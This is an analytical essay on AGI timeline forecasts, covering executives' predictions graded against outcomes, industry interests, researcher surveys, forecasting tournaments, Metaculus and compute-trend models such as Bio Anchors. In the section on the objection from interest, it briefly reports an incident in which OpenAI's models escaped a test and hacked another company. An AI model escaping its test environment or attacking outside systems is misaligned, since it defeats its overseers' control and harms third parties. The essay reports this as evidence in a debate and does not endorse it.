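Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but the date he predicts has hardly changed since January 2025. His forecast then was three to five years, with a midpoint of January 2029. His October 2026 forecast was two to three years, with a midpoint of April 2029, so most of the apparent shift is time passing. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Some give longer windows for early 2026, and InternetUA's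 *AGI може з'явитися до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives his June forecast as about 2030. Compared with those figures, his October forecast is closer.

The three men are also forecasting different things. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Amodei expects a system that beats most people at most tasks, but such a system could still fail that test.

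### Forecasts that have come due

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026. It marks four as missed, all made by people who build AI. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its one hit in five can't be used to estimate how often builders are right. The four misses also differ a good deal.

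**Hinton on radiologists.** Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, worked part-time at Google in 2016 when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has too few. The Ledger's test was whether AI had displaced radiologists, which is not quite what Hinton predicted. He was partly right about the narrower question of reading images. In a test published in January 2020, a Google program outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His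 advice about training was still wrong, because radiologists do more than read images and following it would have made the shortage worse.

**Musk on self-driving cars.** In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis "next year for sure". The drive did not happen by the deadline, and Tesla had no robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. The company opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in the front seat of each car. These misses count against the argument from inside knowledge, because Musk had access to everything Tesla knew, could decide what it worked on, and was forecasting his own product only a year or so ahead. Executives' dates for their own products are often targets meant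 to motivate staff and reassure investors, so they are often unreliable as forecasts.

Musk, who by then also ran the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". On any broad reading, that prediction was wrong. Even in September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models could complete only tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. That figure comes from coding, AI research and cybersecurity, where AI is strongest. In mathematics, Musk looks early rather than wrong, since AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October 2026, including some that had been unsolved for decades.

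At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. The first deadline was therefore September 2025. That spring, the head of Microsoft said AI had written 20–30% of the code in its repositories, and the head of Google gave a figure somewhat over 30% for new code there. In October, Amodei maintained that the 90% forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had set no such limit in March, and most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general. If his account of Anthropic is right, he described his own company accurately but expected the rest of the world to catch up much sooner than it did.

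Even an accurate forecast about AI coding could mislead people about jobs. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, coding then takes 5% of the original working time and everything else still takes 50%. The engineer can therefore do about 1.8 times as much work, not ten times as much.

**Altman on agents.** In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger marks this as missed. By the end of 2025 many people were mocking OpenAI for calling it the "year of agents", but within a few months software engineers were finding coding agents extremely useful. Altman was early by months, at least for software. He also wrote "may", so it is hard to call him wrong at all. Some reporters ignored the hedge. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts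 artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) took the same passage as a forecast of AGI in 2025, though Altman gave no date for AGI. It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

The Ledger's list leaves out some of the builders' successes. Altman forecast in June 2025 that systems capable of novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and they did, with the mathematics results of that autumn. 80,000 Hours still considers the chief executives too optimistic, but concludes that events in 2026 proved them at least partly right.

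### The objection from interest

Executives of AI companies gain when people expect AGI soon, because that expectation attracts investors, customers and talented staff. When Altman said in July 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later that year, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了"奇点"时代* (IT之家, 2026).

OpenAI once had a direct financial stake in the word "AGI". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* describes OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its biggest investors, to define AGI as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Once AGI existed, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. By September 2026 the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called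 AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use without penalty. Because declaring AGI now helps sales and has no downside for OpenAI, the declaration is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Ordinary staff may have less to gain from publicity, but they face social pressure from working among colleagues who expect AGI soon. People who doubt that AGI is near are also less likely to apply for these jobs, and the same self-selection may explain why AGI researchers forecast early dates. Many staff also own shares in their companies.

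The science writer Philip Ball (2026) takes this objection further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He accepts that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, was truly worried. He also accepts that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer who put the risk at 10% or more within a decade, was acting in good faith, but he thinks the number was "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company. Ball remarks that anyone who followed the news could have told that story.

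Ball makes a good point about Coxon, because a job at a laboratory strengthens an argument only if the argument uses something learned there. His broader claim, that industry work makes people less reliable, needs more support. He offers examples, but he would have to compare people in the industry with similar people outside it. Most of his examples concern extinction and medicine, where AI staff have strayed from their own subject, so they don't show that the same people are bad at predicting AI models.

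Defenders of the insiders reply that many of them say things their employers might prefer they didn't. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic joined Hinton and others in warning about AI that automates its own development. They thought a year's worth of advances could come in weeks. They asked for compulsory incident reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work, all of which could slow their own companies. They also listed reasons the acceleration might not happen, such as limited computing power and slow training runs, which people trying only to create excitement would probably have left out. In December Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said that self-improving AI would need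 limits on how fast and how far it could go.

Ball suggests that alarm can be a kind of salesmanship, since a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful. Large companies might also find strict rules easier to bear than small rivals would. But these explanations account less well for warnings from people who resign, because they give up a salary and often influence. Their sacrifice is good evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right, since Simon sincerely believed his forecasts and was wrong.

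Critics of the industry have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company built on a rival approach to AI, so he stands to gain if large language models disappoint. A commentator who has spent years calling AI overhyped would be embarrassed if AGI arrived in 2028. Ball complains that extreme claims about AI attract more clicks than moderate ones, but a headline that calls other people's fears "stupid" competes for the same clicks. Interests also don't always predict what people say. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, yet IT之家 reports that in July 2026 he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation. If we dismissed everyone with an interest, we would rule out almost everyone who knows the subject. Executives' interests are a reason to discount their dates somewhat, but they don't show how large the discount should be.

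### What private information justifies

Inside access mostly gives AI developers' staff a head start. If they use a model six months before its release, they know today roughly what attentive outsiders will know in half a year. They therefore come close to knowing what the best public model will do next spring. The head start helps less in forecasting whether AGI will exist in 2031, because insiders and outsiders alike lack evidence about the years in between.

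Insiders' head start matters more when AI is improving quickly. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, models had solved nearly all of the test. When outsiders' forecasts go out of date that fast, an insider's earlier date may be the one outsiders adopt when they next revise theirs. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously when many of them shorten their timelines, especially if they can say what they saw.

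People can know a model well without knowing how the world will use it. Willison (2025) quotes Brockman's recollection of how OpenAI's staff felt about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022: "None of us were that enamored by it." They had already finished training GPT-4, which may be why the weaker model didn't impress them. Altman has written that OpenAI always expected some tipping point for AI but was surprised that it was ChatGPT. The company knew more about the product than anyone else but did not foresee that its adoption would be among the fastest of any technology.

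Insiders are further from their expertise when they make forecasts about medicine or the economy. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reports Hassabis's claim that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy "beginning in 2030". He could not learn inside a laboratory how long it takes to build and launch the ships. Altman expects great advances in biology, but he concedes that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up a field where experiments are slow and data are scarce. A drug developer has inside knowledge on that question that Altman lacks.

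Even on AI, the heads of laboratories do not always claim they can predict far ahead. In the same December 2026 interview in which he spoke of the eve of the singularity, Altman said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

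## The case for pooling many judgements: surveys and forecasting tournaments

Pooling combines many people's estimates, so that no single forecaster's enthusiasm or financial interest counts for much. It also spares someone who trusts the people who build AI from having to choose among Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the insiders who disagree with all three. Its supporters rely on findings from other subjects that individual experts forecast politics and economics badly, and that averages of many forecasts do better, especially when the forecasters have been accurate before.

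### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments that followed

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He might ask whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, and they would give a probability for each outcome. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts as a group did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent change would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than the obscure ones. People who explained events by one big idea did worst, above all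 on long-range questions in their own specialty.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Over four years it posed about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Five university-led teams entered. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, another psychologist, led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its combined forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

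The project gave more weight to volunteers with good records. It also moved the combined probability further from 50%, because people who each hold a different piece of the evidence tend to be too cautious. If five people each have an independent reason for saying 70%, someone who knew all five reasons would usually say more than 70%. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. They kept beating the other volunteers in later years, so their success was not just luck.

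Part of the benefit of averaging forecasts is arithmetic. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how widely they are spread. Suppose three people forecast AGI in 2030, 2050 and 2070, and it arrives in 2040. Their average forecast, 2050, is off by ten years, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average about 367, and the variance is about 267. Because variance is never negative, the group's average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, although the best member may do better.

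Tetlock's work gives more reason to distrust one pundit's date for AGI than to trust a crowd's, because AGI forecasters lack most of what made good forecasting possible in these tournaments. Most of IARPA's questions closed within a year, so volunteers could learn from their mistakes. Many questions also had a base rate. Someone forecasting whether a president will lose office, for example, can start from how often presidents do. AGI has no base rate because there are no earlier arrivals to count. Tetlock also found that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and many AGI forecasts are for dates further away than that.

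### Surveys of published AI researchers

Katja Grace and AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times, with almost the same questions. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 they invited about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. They mainly asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, and defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

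| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by | 50% chance of machines doing all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

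The dates in the table summarise many forecasts, and none is a typical respondent's own. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve for all tasks reached 50% in 2047. If half the respondents had been certain of 2040 and the other half certain of 2100, the average curve would have reached 50% in 2040, a date that half of them thought sixty years too early. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. AI Impacts first published the date from its 2022 survey as 2059, which became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.

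The response rate was 15%, so the people who replied might differ from those who did not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit after seeing the questions. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A fully representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Large surveys of busy professionals often have response rates this low, and the wording of the questions shifted the answers far more than any difference AI Impacts found between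 respondents and non-respondents.

### All tasks and all occupations

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a random group of respondents the question about all tasks, and 1,714 people answered. Another 774 answered a question about the "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because the groups were random, they should have held similar views. Yet their combined dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, and the gap had been even wider in 2016 and 2022. An occupation consists of tasks, so people with a settled view of the future would have given similar dates for both questions.

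Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when four jobs would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in general. Some respondents may also have pictured robots only when they read about occupations, or estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

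A second framing effect appeared within the question about all tasks. Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues could not tell which was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

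These effects suggest that many respondents had no definite timeline before the survey and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. The effects can be much larger on less familiar questions. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be somewhat less susceptible because they are more used to numbers.

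News reports that say "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" give only one of two answers from the same population. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts acknowledged that its headline date left out the answers about occupations and called the omission biased. Including both sets of answers would put the 2023 date between 2047 and 2116, depending on the weight given to each.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stayed nearly constant. The forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Framing cannot explain the shift, because even the version of the question that tends to produce later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022. Over the same year, researchers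 changed their minds much less about the concrete steps towards this distant, vaguely imagined goal. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

### Four months of argument

If experts and skilled forecasters disagree because each group lacks what the other knows, discussion should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some in AI and others in nuclear war, biological weapons or extinction in general. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100 and answered dozens of questions about the nearer future.

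The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute put them into mixed teams, where they wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

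Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Superforecasters also gave a lower estimate of extinction from any cause, at 1% against 6%.

This makes it harder to justify pooling the two groups. Averaging works best when people differ because of random mistakes, but four months of argument should have removed some of those. The participants seem instead to have started from different assumptions about how to reason about such a question. One side gave more weight to how rarely predictions of doom come true, and the other to arguments about what very capable machines would do. The pooled estimate also depends a good deal on the type of average. An ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is about 1.7%, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities,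 is about 1.1%.

A smaller set of 33 superforecasters in the tournament also forecast AGI, and according to 80,000 Hours their median estimate was a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, whose members also have outstanding forecasting records, gave a similar probability, 28%, for a date 18 years earlier, 2030. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, which probably explains part of the gap. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, perhaps because they already thought it important.

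### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025 and surveys the same people every month or so. It has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-authored. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and over a thousand members of the public. Many of its questions have deadlines, so the forecasts can be scored. The median expert, for instance, expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of working hours.

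LEAP uses "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who answered its *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. This breadth helps with questions about the economy or regulation and makes the panel less dependent on one profession's habits of thought. It also means that LEAP's expert median for AGI mostly reflects the opinions of people who do not build AI.

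LEAP asked for AGI dates in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a harder test, defining AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

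To avoid arguments over whether a system qualifies, the institute made the panel the judge. It first asked how likely it was that more than half the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it did, and the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

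The experts' answers therefore imply a roughly even chance of AGI by the late 2050s, several years later than a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" would suggest. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on AGI arriving this century is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

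Questions that the panel itself judges have caused confusion before. In an earlier wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. In its report, the institute treated the answers as the probabilities of each scenario. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 20% for rapid progress if she expected 20% of her colleagues to choose it. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

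The eighth wave allows a comparison with 2022, when superforecasters in the persuasion tournament were much less worried about AI's long-run dangers than experts were. By 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than LEAP's experts did, and they thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks, with an 80% success rate, by 2028 rather than 2030. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and the experts both changed. Still, the superforecasters responded to new evidence, as people with strong forecasting records should.

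### Metaculus and its moving date

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and change it at any time, so its dates respond to news much faster than a yearly survey can. In 2020 its forecasters put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025 their median was around 2031. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, so the expected wait had grown by a year.

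These dates belong to a question with four conditions, all of which a single system must meet:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and sound, against judges who are trying to expose it.
- It can direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of academic knowledge.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

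The academic and programming tests are no longer hard for leading models, so the date now depends mostly on the Turing test and the model-car assembly test. Metaculus's separate question on "weak" AGI omits the assembly test but requires a system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game that has little to do with most people's worries about AGI.

Metaculus forecasters are self-selected. The site's AGI date combines nearly 2,000 forecasts, but 80,000 Hours suspects that most came from people unusually interested in AI. That would help explain why the Metaculus median is more than a decade earlier than LEAP's, although the two definitions also differ.

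### Objections to trusting the crowd

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and know of no evidence that their respondents are unusually good at prediction. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they chose computing and mathematical work more often than any other category. They may have been judging difficulty by what they found difficult themselves.

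AI Impacts replies that a government's decision to regulate AI, or not to, already depends on a guess about how fast it will improve, and that the rough estimates of thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated assumption. 80,000 Hours adds that expert disagreement can be useful information. If 30% of engineers thought an aeroplane would explode, nobody would board it just because the other 70% disagreed. Both replies justify taking an early date for AGI seriously as a possibility, but they do little to support 2047 over 2035 or 2070.

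Superforecasters earned their title on other subjects. They usually start by assuming that dramatic change is rare within any given year, which works well for elections and wars but could mislead them about a technology that is improving quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Their defenders can answer that the habits behind good forecasting, such as considering several explanations and revising often, should work on any subject once a forecaster has learned enough about it. The superforecasters' shift between 2022 and 2026 gives that answer some support, but it also shows that their earlier figures were a poor guide to what they would think after looking at AI more closely.

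The most serious problem is that averaging cannot remove an error everyone shares. Suppose each of n people makes a forecast with an independent random error of typical size σ and a shared bias of b years. The expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n. With 2,778 respondents and a typical random error of 30 years, the random part shrinks to about seven months. If the shared bias makes forecasts ten years too late, the average remains ten years too late however many people take part, so a narrow margin of error does not show that the average is accurate. Grace and colleagues note that the margin of error around their 2023 average was narrower than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because researchers agreed more.

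Researchers made an error of this kind in their forecasts about mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Surveying more of the same researchers would not have reduced the error, though including more people like Todd would have reduced it a little.

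Supporters of pooling recommend combining groups that are likely to make different mistakes, as LEAP does with researchers, superforecasters and economists. This is sound advice, but these groups read the same news and try the same models, and all of them moved their dates earlier after ChatGPT, so they may still share some mistakes. Someone who believes the whole crowd is wrong also has to say whether its dates are too early or too late. A poll cannot settle that, so they need evidence about AI itself, such as measurements of how fast its abilities are growing.

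## The case for modelling trends: from Bio Anchors to AI 2027

People who forecast AI by extending measured trends treat forecasting as a separate skill from building AI. A reader of a published model can change an assumption she doubts and see how far the predicted date moves, whereas she has little except Amodei's reputation by which to judge one of his dates. The modeller's credentials matter less because anyone who finds a mistake can show it to everyone else.

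### How Bio Anchors arrived at 2050

The best-known early forecasting model, usually called Bio Anchors, came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

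She first estimated how much computing a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020, starting from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. She put the brain's computation at the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and guessed that an AI model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs were still cruder than evolution's. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and published results suggested about 10¹³ for one of that size.

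The computing needed for training is then C = F × H × D. F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. D is the 10¹³ examples. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. C is therefore about 10²⁹ × H. When a model learns to predict the next word, H may be about a second. If it has to learn from the outcomes of whole research projects, H could be a year or more. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her range runs from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, so H alone can change the estimate of C by a factor of a billion.

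She divided that range into three "anchors" and added three more from biology. The table combines her weights with the medians in Epoch AI's explanation of the report. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
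| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

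For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated natural selection as a single training run. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm, and that together they performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. At that rate, a thirtieth of a second of evolution involved as much computation as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game *StarCraft II*.

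Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement, and she said they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. But she also gave reasons for them. For example, AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, and if a similar amount of computing were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10²⁷, which mainly affected the lifetime anchor.

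Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for this much computing, using three trends:

- **Hardware.** The price of computing halves about every two and a half years.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. That doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

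A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. By 2045 the price has halved eight times, so a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending has by then reached its cap of roughly $440 billion, which buys about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to train the model every two and a half years, the requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10³¹ in 2045. A developer could therefore just about afford the model in 2045.

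Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to lead Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the method even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the date when training one gigantic model becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper limit, because this is an unusually brute-force way to build AI and researchers may find a cheaper one first.

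### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up AI research before transformative AI exists. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added the effect of earlier AI on research. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap between the two in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so one FLOP counts as ten if algorithms become ten times as efficient.

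Davidson's best guess was that the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. In a simple calculation with human effort alone, effective compute grew about threefold a year, which put the two systems eight years apart. Including more of the practical bottlenecks raised the estimate to about twelve years. He then assumed that partly capable AI would speed up research and raise investment, and the estimate fell to five years. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

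Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Bio Anchors, even though he used the same estimates of the computing AGI would need. Some of the difference comes from the feedback loop. The rest comes from allowing companies to spend more on the largest training run, and from the possibility that they could automate everything sooner by using huge amounts of computing to run less capable AI. He left out data shortages and the delays between developing a system and using it, both of which would make the date later.

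Davidson's model has many more parts than Cotra's, so few readers could check it on paper. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the institute coded the model and put it on a website where anyone can enter different inputs.

### The input that failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, examined why Bio Anchors now looks too slow. He drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out a trend towards longer training runs. Their large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3 times.

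Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, which moves the date from about 2041 to about 2031.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image-recognition models, which found that a model from 2019 needed 44 times less computing than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been working directly on the image test, and nobody could work directly on a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra had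 warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting only the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress would have brought it very close to today's views, and that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's calculation only partly supports this. Epoch AI's growth rates moved the central date in the online version of the model from 2040 to late 2034. The remaining shift of several years, to about 2030, depended on Crox's assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to ground in evidence.

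It is also too early to call Cotra's date wrong. Measurements have shown that one of her inputs was badly off, but the retrospective calls a date in the 2050s implausible based on what other forecasters now believe. Cotra also moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. If most forecasters share a mistake about what AGI requires, their agreement is not evidence against 2050.

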